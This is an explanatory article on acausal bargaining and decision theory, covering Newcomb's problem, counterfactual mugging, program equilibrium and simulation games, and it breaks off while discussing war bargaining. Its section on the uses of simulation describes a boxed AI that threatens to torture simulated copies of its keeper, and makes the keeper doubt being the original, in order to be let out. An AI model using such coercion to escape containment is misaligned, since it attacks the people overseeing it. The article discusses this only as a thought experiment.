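# Acausal negotiation with simulated minds: the thought experiments and their reception

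## What is an acausal bargain?

Acausal trade is a bargain between agents that have no contact with each other. An agent is anything that makes choices, whether a person or a computer program. Each agent does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. The trade is called "acausal" because neither agent's decision affects the other agent. Acausal blackmail is the hostile counterpart, a threat that works only because the victim predicts what the threatener will do, without any communication between them.

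Acausal bargaining is a topic in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, a forum that the artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It became the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in clear reasoning and the future of AI. Members have asked whether enemies could negotiate through simulations of one another, and whether an AI could coerce its keeper by threatening copies of the keeper. They have also asked whether superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human at nearly every task, could make deals when they are too far apart for any signal ever to pass between them. The best-known product of these discussions is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it.

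All these scenarios assume that an agent can have a reason to act in a certain way because someone else predicts its action. Philosophers debated that assumption decades before LessWrong existed, when they discussed a puzzle about two boxes called Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) introduced it to a wider public by printing Nozick's own restatement in *Scientific American*. A player may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A contains $1,000. The contents of box B depend on a predictor (an agent that forecasts another's choice, by simulation or otherwise, and acts on the forecast). The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected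 the player to take both. The predictor has an excellent record, and the contents of both boxes are fixed before the player chooses.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. To apply it, suppose that the predictor is right with probability q, whichever choice the player makes. The average winnings are then:

- for taking only box B, q × $1,000,000;
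- for taking both boxes, $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000.

The first sum is larger when 2,000,000 × q exceeds 1,001,000, which means when q is above 0.5005. A predictor with an accuracy of 50.05%, hardly better than a coin, is therefore the break-even point, because the million at stake is a thousand times the sure thousand. At 99% accuracy the comparison is $990,000 against $11,000. At exactly 50% it is $500,000 against $501,000, and the EDT player takes both boxes. (The sums treat every dollar as equally valuable. A player who cared less about the second half-million than the first would have a different threshold.)

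Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. A CDT player reasons that box B is already full or empty and that no choice can now change it. If p is the player's probability that it is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, so the CDT player takes both boxes however good the predictor is, and almost always leaves with $1,000.

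One-boxers point out that they end up rich. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, sets out the two-boxers' reply before rejecting it. The predictor almost always gives one-boxers a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and two-boxers a choice between nothing and $1,000. Since one-boxers take the smaller sum and two-boxers the larger, on this view the predictor has given better options to people who choose badly. A friend who could see into box B would advise taking both boxes, whatever was in it.

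Nozick added a case against EDT. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its bearers towards scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball. Choosing baseball would be good news, since it would suggest that he lacks the gene, but it cannot change whether he has it, and Nozick thought it absurd to give up graduate school for that reason. Defenders of EDT can reply that the son already has the bad news once he notices his own liking for books, so he learns nothing more from the choice. Carlsmith finds that reply good for some versions of such cases but doubtful where the agent cannot observe its own motives. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner to resolve Newcomb's paradox, 89 wanted only box B, as EDT recommends, and 37 wanted both.

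### The prisoner's dilemma and the exact copy

Newcomb's problem has one chooser and one predictor, but a bargain needs two choosers. The standard model of a situation with two choosers is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players in separate rooms each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They score points as follows, with the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
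|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **Defect** | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a stranger's choice is unrelated to one's own, defecting gives 15 points instead of 10 when the stranger cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 when the stranger defects. Two players who therefore both defect get 1 point each, although they would have got 10 each by cooperating.

In Carlsmith's version, the player is a deterministic computer program and the other player is an exact copy of it. The authorities make the copy, place it far away, and feed both programs identical inputs. Barring a malfunction, the two must do the same thing as a matter of logic. If one writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the other writes the same sentence on its own. The outcomes worth 15 and 0 can no longer occur, so the player is choosing between 10 and 1.

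An EDT player cooperates, but a CDT player still defects. The CDT player assigns the same probability c to the copy cooperating whatever it does itself, so it values cooperating at 10c and defecting at 1 + 14c, which is always more. Carlsmith considers this the strongest evidence that CDT is wrong, because the calculation relies on combinations of choices that the player knows are impossible. Defenders of CDT give the same reply as they do about the boxes, that the copy is in another room and the player's choice doesn't cause the copy's.

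An EDT player may cooperate even with an inexact copy. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability r. Cooperating is then worth 10r and defecting 15 − 14r, so with these payoffs an EDT player cooperates when r is above 0.625. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the dilemma between twins and Newcomb's problem are the same decision problem.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, thought that rationality alone would make ordinary reasoners alike enough for an acausal bargain. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both write 39, though neither influences the other. If the prisoner's dilemma has a rational answer, every fully rational player must find the same one, so either all cooperate or all defect, and all are better off cooperating. Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational,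 count on the others to be rational, and count on the others to do the same.

In 1983 Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends. Each sent in one choice, which was played against the choices of the nineteen others. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0 instead of 15, 10, 1 and 0. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to the idea: one tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector. Perhaps the most instructive reply came from a friend who noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate, and defected to profit from them. He had accurately used his own mind to simulate theirs, but then treated his final decision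 as unconnected to theirs.

The result does not refute the argument about ideal reasoners, but it is evidence against assuming that clever people reason that way. Hofstadter also saw how easily superrational cooperation could break down. In a variant proposed by the mathematician Bob Wolf, each of twenty people may press a button for a certain $100. If nobody presses, everyone receives $1,000, but if anyone does, those who didn't press receive nothing. A player who suspects that someone else might press soon realises that the others have the same suspicion, and the doubt grows until pressing looks like the only safe choice.

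### From resemblance to trade

Parties to an acausal trade need not be copies, or even similar, and may want entirely different things, provided that each can predict the other well enough. Suppose each can do the other a favour that loses the giver 1 unit of value and gains the receiver 10. The partner gives exactly when it predicts that the agent will give, and its prediction is correct with probability q. The agent's expected value is 10q − 1 if it gives and 10(1 − q) if it withholds. An EDT agent therefore gives when q is above 0.55. A CDT agent withholds at every q, because it treats the partner's choice as already settled.

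An acausal bargain gives an agent a reason to be generous only if its partner's generosity depends on correctly predicting the agent's. If the partner would give regardless, a purely selfish agent would accept the gift and return nothing, and if the partner would never give, the agent would have nothing to trade for. When both sides set this condition, their predictions seem circular because each depends on the other. Computer scientists have resolved this circularity for programs that read each other's code.

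### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

EDT supports trades of this kind, but the same rule also seems to imply that Nozick's would-be scholar should not go to graduate school. Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which an agent takes only box B in Newcomb's problem and still goes to graduate school. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) distinguished the cases by asking what a CDT agent would commit to in advance. If warned before the prediction, such an agent would commit to taking only box B, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the money there. It would see no point in committing to avoid an act that a gene merely makes more likely, because the commitment would not change whether it had the gene.

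Timeless decision theory (TDT) builds on that difference. It treats a decision as the output of a computation, and the same computation, or a correlated one, may also run elsewhere, for instance in the predictor's model of the player. An agent who follows TDT takes one box and can cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Yudkowsky presented the theory as a formal version of superrationality.

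LessWrong members were debating TDT in 2009, before Yudkowsky had written it up. On 13 August that year, Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, remarking that there seemed little hope of seeing Yudkowsky's version soon. Dai's proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the TDT paper to 2010 and functional decision theory (FDT) to October 2017.

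Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that leads to the best outcome, taking into account everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. *Functional Decision Theory* compares an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but imagining one giving a different answer requires imagining the other giving it too. An FDT player therefore treats box B as full if it takes one box and empty if it takes two, so it takes one. It cooperates with its copy for the same reason. A gene contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so the agent treats the gene as fixed and does what it enjoys.

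Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They argue that the predictor considers only which boxes people will take, not how they reason, and that anyone can take one box. Critics remain unpersuaded. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory*, for example, defends taking both boxes even when the player can see that both are full.

### Counterfactual mugging

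In both puzzles so far, the agent chooses without knowing what the other side has done. An acausal trader may face a harder choice, because it may already know that its partner's half of the deal belongs to the past, or to a course of events that never happened. Vladimir Nesov posed this problem in March 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A highly reliable and honest predictor, which LessWrong writers call Omega, announces that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay $100 on tails. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks for the $100. The game will never be repeated.

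Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. CDT and EDT agents both refuse because they take the tails result as given and choose the best act from there. According to the LessWrong entry *updateless decision theory*, both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

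A UDT agent pays because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face. Updating usually means ruling out the possibilities that new evidence excludes. An updateless agent still notices that the coin landed tails, and its policy may call for different acts on heads and on tails, but it keeps the heads branch in its calculation.

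In Dai's theory, the agent regards itself as a program and looks for every place in the world where that program, or anything logically equivalent to it, receives its current input. It then picks the output that leads to the best collection of possible histories. Omega's forecasting routine is one such place. Dai wrote the game as a few lines of code in which the agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it finishes with $0 in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it finishes with $100 in both. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent compares complete policies instead of choosing an output for each input separately.

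TDT has no settled answer to this problem, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that also ranks policies. They want agents to act as they would have committed themselves to act, which suggests that the agent should pay.

| | Newcomb's problem | Exact copy | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | defect | refuse |
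| EDT | one box | cooperate | refuse |
| TDT | one box | cooperate | unsettled |
| FDT | one box | cooperate | pay, if it ranks policies |
| UDT | one box | cooperate | pay |

Paying also has critics, since it violates what the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent certain of what each option will bring should take the best one. Carlsmith does not think this objection decisive, and worries more about how much an agent is supposed to forget. It could evaluate its policies from the moment before the toss, from childhood, or from a state in which it did not yet know basic facts of logic, and the best policy may depend on which it uses.

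A reader of Nesov's post raised a different problem by inventing "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Defenders of UDT reply that someone who has just met Omega has far more reason to believe in Omega than in No-mega. That reply is reasonable in a puzzle where the agent has met Omega, but it helps less when an agent has to guess which predictors exist.

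None of these newer theories has displaced CDT, which remains widely held among philosophers. Surveys have asked about Newcomb's problem, though a person's choice of boxes is an imperfect test of which theory they accept. In the 2020 survey described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% chose some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Among 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same data. So the reasoning behind acausal trade starts from a minority but not fringe position among specialists.

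### Three uses of a simulation

Many stories about acausal bargaining involve a simulation, a computation that reproduces what a mind would do in enough detail to predict it and perhaps to be conscious itself. Simulations serve three purposes in these stories, and an argument that works for one can fail for another. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, includes all three.

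One use of a simulation is to predict what someone will do. Alexander imagines two players in a prisoner's dilemma who cannot talk, each with a supercomputer running a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each consults the simulation to find out what the other will do. The simulation doesn't need to feel anything for this to work, and prediction does not strictly require a simulation. Carlsmith points out that a predictor might work from a person's genes, or from watching many similar people.

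A simulation can also serve as a hostage. In a scenario Alexander takes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, an AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it is running a million conscious copies of the keeper and will torture them unless the keeper lets it out. The threat depends less on how accurate the copies are than on whether they can suffer, and it fails if the keeper does not care about them.

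The AI then uses the same copies to make the indifferent keeper doubt being the original. It says that all the copies are hearing this same conversation. If that is true, and if the keeper should consider each of the million and one listeners equally likely to be the original, the keeper's chance of being the original is about one in a million. Those odds give the keeper a selfish motive to obey.

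Doubt about whether one is a simulation can change even a CDT agent's behaviour. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor works by simulating the player, that the player thinks it equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and that both care only about the original's winnings. If the player is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If the player is the original, taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000. The expected gain is therefore $500,000 from taking one box and $500 from taking both, so the CDT player takes one. Several writers have hoped to rescue CDT in this way.

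Carlsmith replies that the rescue fails for a player who cares only about itself. A simulation that will be switched off straight after choosing has nothing to gain from either option, so only the case in which the player is the original matters, and in that case CDT favours taking both boxes. The boxed AI, however, threatens to torture the copy that refuses, so even a keeper who cares for nobody else and strictly follows CDT would still have a reason to open the box.

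## How can simulating another mind replace talking to it?

In Scott Alexander's thought experiment, two players, A and B, sit in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma for the same payoffs as before (15, 10, 1 and 0).

If A uses the simulation only to find out what B is planning, both do badly. A sees that B plans to defect and decides to defect too, and B, watching its own simulation of A, sees no reason to change course. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander suggests using the simulations to bargain instead:

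1. A decides to offer a deal in which both cooperate, and thinks through the terms.
2. B's simulation of A has the same thoughts, so B learns of the offer although nothing has left A's room.
3. The terms ask B to accept by thinking that it agrees.
4. A looks for that thought in its simulation of B, and cooperates if it is there.
5. B checks A in the same way.

Alexander says that this takes no trust, because each player can see in advance that the other will go through with the deal. To make this easier to picture, he describes each room as containing both brains, one real and one simulated, so the whole negotiation can take place in each room separately and will end the same way in both.

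### The infinite regress

A perfect simulation of B has to include what B learns from its computer. That computer is simulating A, who is watching a simulation of B, and so on without end. The problem is worst at the fourth step. A can look up whether B has thought "I agree", but A needs to know what B will finally do, which depends on what B sees A finally do.

The same trouble appears in a two-line program that runs the opponent's program and then does whatever it does. When two copies are run against each other, each run starts another and neither ever gives an answer. The loop arises because both players choose their programs at once. In Filan's podcast episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes that the program would work if one player moved first. If A published it and B then chose a program in reply, B would do best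 to choose one that cooperates.

Alexander's picture of parallel negotiations seems to avoid the regress, since the two minds in each room could talk without simulators of their own. But the players still have to act after the talking stops. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers two AI agents who watch one simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma and then play it for real. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome, meaning the only one in which neither player would gain by changing its strategy alone. Agents who have just watched the simulation know that they are not in it and that nobody will react to what they do next, so each prefers 15 to 10. This analysis treats the other agent's choice as settled, as CDT does, so a promise made by a simulated mind does not bind the real one. An FDT agent facing a near-copy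 of itself might still cooperate.

### Programs that read each other's code

Researchers have made more progress by replacing the brains with computer programs. Each player submits a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

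Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 10. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described the same program in the 1980s.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can compare source code instead of simulating the other program, so there is no infinite regress, but the arrangement is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that the programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is in Python and the other in C++. Two strangers would have to write exactly the same characters without consulting each other, which is hardly easier than making a deal without talking.

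Comparing code can also make unfair deals stable. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Under this theorem, players can sustain any average payoffs that their independent choices could produce, provided that each gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, that minimum is 1. Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60% of the time, so they average 6 and 12 respectively. The exploited player accepts this because its partner would answer any other program with defection. The partner could even cooperate as little as 10% of the time, which would give it 14.5 and the exploited player 1.

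### Proofs instead of simulations

A sturdier program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. One method is to search for a mathematical proof about the opponent's behaviour. The program might look for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and cooperate if it finds one. When the opponent is a copy, both halves of that sentence describe the same behaviour, so the proof is trivial. A few extra spaces in the copy's code make the proof only slightly longer.

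FairBot has a simpler rule, though its behaviour is harder to work out. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) was the first paper to describe FairBot in print. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each program's choice seems to depend on the other's. Critch put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

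The two FairBots do cooperate, because of a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem concerns formal systems such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
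2. The first step follows directly from FairBot's code, so the system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Both FairBots find a proof of P, and both cooperate.

The proof covers every level of the regress at once, so FairBot doesn't have to work through them one by one. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because it will never find a proof that a defector cooperates.

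The outcome depends on which proof a program looks for. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, although their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, because Löb's theorem applies in the same way with "defect" in place of "cooperate" and lets them prove that they will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets FairBot, with a computer-checked proof. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code produces the other, so by symmetry the two must act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and scores 15, while CupodBot cooperates and scores 0.

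FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 10 when it could have had 15 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same 2014 paper, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against an unconditional cooperator but cooperates with FairBot, which cooperates in return.

Barasz and colleagues originally defined these programs as searching through proofs of any length, which no real computer could finish. Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Two FairBots with such limits cooperate once both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. PrudentBot is harder to adapt, because its extra test may require a proof that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than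 the search itself, and how much longer depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

Critch also returned to the two rooms, placing a FairBot in each, on separate computers that print their answers at the same moment. A CDT reasoner would have either FairBot print "defect", for the same reason as with an exact copy. Critch replied that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it, so the outcome worth 15 is not available. A defender of CDT can answer that the causal influence came earlier, when each program received the other's code. This is a fair point, and it marks a real difference between program equilibrium, where the programs are given each other's code, and acausal trade, where the traders have to work it out for themselves.

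### Ending the regress with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes a program that can simulate its opponent without an endless regress. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two copies meet, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on until one simulation cooperates without looking. Every level above copies that cooperation, so both real programs cooperate. Since each level has a probability ε of being the last, the regress ends after about 1/ε levels on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

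An opponent that always defects gets 15 when the program cooperates without simulating it, which happens with probability ε, and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 15ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 14ε. If ε is below 9/14, or about 0.64, this is less than the 10 it could have had by cooperating.

| ε | Average number of levels | Score of an opponent that always defects | Program's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
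| 0.01 | 100 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |

Occasional defection is a more effective way to cheat. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p in each run, simulated or real. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability f = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent averages 10pf + (1 − p)(1 + 14f). If ε is above 1/2, the opponent gains by lowering p slightly from 1. For example, at ε = 0.6, always defecting earns 9.4, but defecting one time in ten earns about 10.08. Full cooperation is therefore the best reply only if ε is at most 1/2. The same calculation with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 gives the limit of 2/3 that Oesterheld (2022) states in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

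A smaller ε protects better against defectors but makes the computation longer. Filan suggested to Oesterheld that this was wasteful, since two FairBots need only find one proof. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the repetition. His program also has a practical advantage because it only has to run its opponent, while FairBot has to prove something about its opponent's output, which may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network.

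The 2022 note proves that Oesterheld's program, FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. Players who have never spoken could therefore choose different programs and still cooperate, whereas Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

The method fails with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and for small ε the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the depth of the simulations in advance. The programs can then achieve any payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem that give every player strictly more than its minimum. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve all the payoffs the theorem allows. Players in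 sealed rooms would therefore have to get the numbers before the doors closed.

Kovařík and colleagues used a similar idea to repair their experiment with the watched simulation. In the new version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and at each level there is a 1% chance that the device goes no further. The agents can no longer tell whether they are real. Suppose each agent cooperates until it sees a defection and defects from then on. An agent who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real, in which case defecting gains it 5 points. If it is simulated, the agents watching it will defect in turn, and its real counterpart will get 1 point instead of 10. The expected loss from defecting is 8.91 points and the expected gain is 0.05, so the agent cooperates.

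The simulated agents in this model care only about what happens in the real world. Carlsmith's selfish simulation would have no reason to cooperate, because it has nothing to gain from either choice. The arrangement can also support extortion. For example, one agent could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

### Paying to simulate someone

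Simulating another agent may take a lot of resources, and only one side may be able to do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this case with an example. Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit equally. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects the AI to defect, so she walks away and neither side gains anything.

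Suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, Bobble, and learn exactly what it will do. If she always did this, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the fee by trusting it instead, so always simulating is not an equilibrium. In the equilibrium that helps both sides, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking.

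- If Alice simulates, she gains $25,000 in 93% of cases and pays the fee in all of them, an average of $16,250.
- If she trusts blindly, she gains $25,000 in 93% of cases and loses $100,000 in the other 7%, which also averages $16,250.
- Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting it gets $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average.

Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and both do better than if Alice had walked away. Lowering the fee does not make Alice simulate more often. At $1,000, she still simulates five times in six, but Bobble defects only 1% of the time. The paper proves a more general result. If lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulation is cheap enough, then, subject to a technical condition about ties, there is an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the original game.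 However, the equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away still exists.

The theorem assumes that Alice learns exactly what the AI will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues consider a robot whose choice depends on a random number that Alice cannot predict, so she learns only how likely it is to cooperate. In their example, Alice and the robot's owner, Bob, would each gain $20,000 from cooperation, and Alice would lose $100,000 if the robot defected. Once she has paid for the simulation, she trusts any robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time. Bob has no reason to offer much more than that, which leaves Alice too little profit to cover the simulation fee. She therefore doesn't simulate and walks away as before. Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot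 partially, without the robot knowing, because Bob must then offer a cooperation rate of about 88% to earn her full trust.

### When simulation makes players worse off

The 2023 paper also describes games in which simulation does harm. In one, two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. One partner protects the profits with a four-letter password, which the other may try to guess. There are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to prison, so the second partner doesn't try. If the second partner could simulate the first choosing a password with little effort, stealing the money would be easy. The first partner would foresee this and refuse to start the business, leaving both worse off.

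In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the ability to simulate can benefit only the simulator. But it can also hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and optional. Take a game with these payoffs, the simulator's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Being predictable gives the simulated player the advantage of moving first. Without simulation, that player chooses Left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does, and the simulator answers with Down and gets 2. If the player expects to be simulated, it can choose Right instead, knowing that the simulator will see this and answer with Up. The simulator then gets only 1, and the simulated player gets 2.

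### What the proofs assume

Program equilibrium requires code that the other side can read, or at least run. Critch calls this "an extreme scenario" for two people. Oesterheld says he may have a vague model of how someone else's brain works, but no source code to run. He thinks governments come somewhat closer, since they publish constitutions and laws that constrain what they will do.

AI systems come closer still, and researchers have begun to test them in these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote Python programs that read and adapted to each other's code in repeated games. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using a language model to interpret an opponent's code instead of searching for a proof. This is more practical, but it gives up the certainty that FairBot's safety depends on.

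The proofs also assume that the program a player submits is the one that will run. The 2023 paper on simulation warns that the other side might supply fake code, or change its code after sharing it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. In their experiments with eight programs, cooperation generally rose as the programs had more information about each other. People can easily change their plans without showing it. Someone may sincerely agree to a deal, be correctly predicted to agree, and still change their mind a minute later.

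Even if each program could read the other perfectly, the players would still not know which deal to make. Always defecting would remain an equilibrium, as would a deal that gives A 12 and B 6 and one that gives A 6 and B 12. If each player submits a program that accepts only the deal favouring that player and punishes anything else, both defect and get 1. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common, and with their eight programs, every population they sampled ended up fully cooperative. But in those populations, programs that did badly were eliminated over many generations, whereas the players in the two rooms choose only once. People who face such a choice usually agree on a deal by talking or follow a custom they already share.

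## Could simulated envoys prevent a war?

Governments on the brink of war can usually talk to each other, but sometimes they fight anyway. This puzzles bargaining theorists, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared. One cause of war is that a country may be unable to prove its strength without revealing secrets that the strength depends on. In *Suicide Diplomats as Alternative to Ems*, the blogger tomasbjartur discusses envoys who could learn such secrets but never take them home. The envoys might be emulations, which are simulations copied from particular people's brains.

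### Why wars are hard to explain

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If each has an even chance of winning the whole territory, fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Any division that gives A between 40 and 60 is therefore at least as good as war for both. If A's chance of winning is p, the range runs from 100p − 10 to 100p + 10. Its width is always 20, the two sides' combined cost of war.

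In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that there is a range of settlements both sides prefer to war whenever war is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling. He doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since states can add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting.

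Fearon found two explanations more convincing. One is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is that they may be unable to commit to a deal that both sides prefer to war. The blogger Linch adds two more in *The Puzzle of War*. The first is that leaders may be irrational or may gain personally from a war that harms their country, and the second is that some states may want to fight for reasons such as honour or hatred. Envoys who share secrets address only the problem of private information.

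That problem is enough to cause a war in the example. Suppose A believes it has an 80% chance of winning, when the true figure is 50%. A expects 70 from fighting and demands at least that much. B knows the true odds and will concede at most 60, so no division satisfies both.

### The disclosure problem

In tomasbjartur's version, A is confident because it believes its superweapon is indestructible, but B has found a way to destroy it. B could correct A's estimate by explaining the method, but A would then repair the weapon. If the repair raised A's true chance of winning to 80%, the value to B of fighting would fall from 40 to 10.

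Simply announcing that a method exists would achieve little, because B would have the same reason to say so if it were bluffing. When Russia warned in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, German leaders had already told their ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia is closer to the superweapon case. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

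Linch reports an objection from a game theorist, that fully rational opponents who start from the same assumptions should not be able to go on knowingly disagreeing. A should at least suspect that B is hiding something. But A may have good reason to take the risk. Suppose its 80% estimate is an average of two possibilities:

- With probability 3/4, B has no answer to the weapon, and A would win 90% of the time. B would then expect nothing from fighting and would accept almost any offer.
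- With probability 1/4, B has an answer, and A would win 50% of the time.

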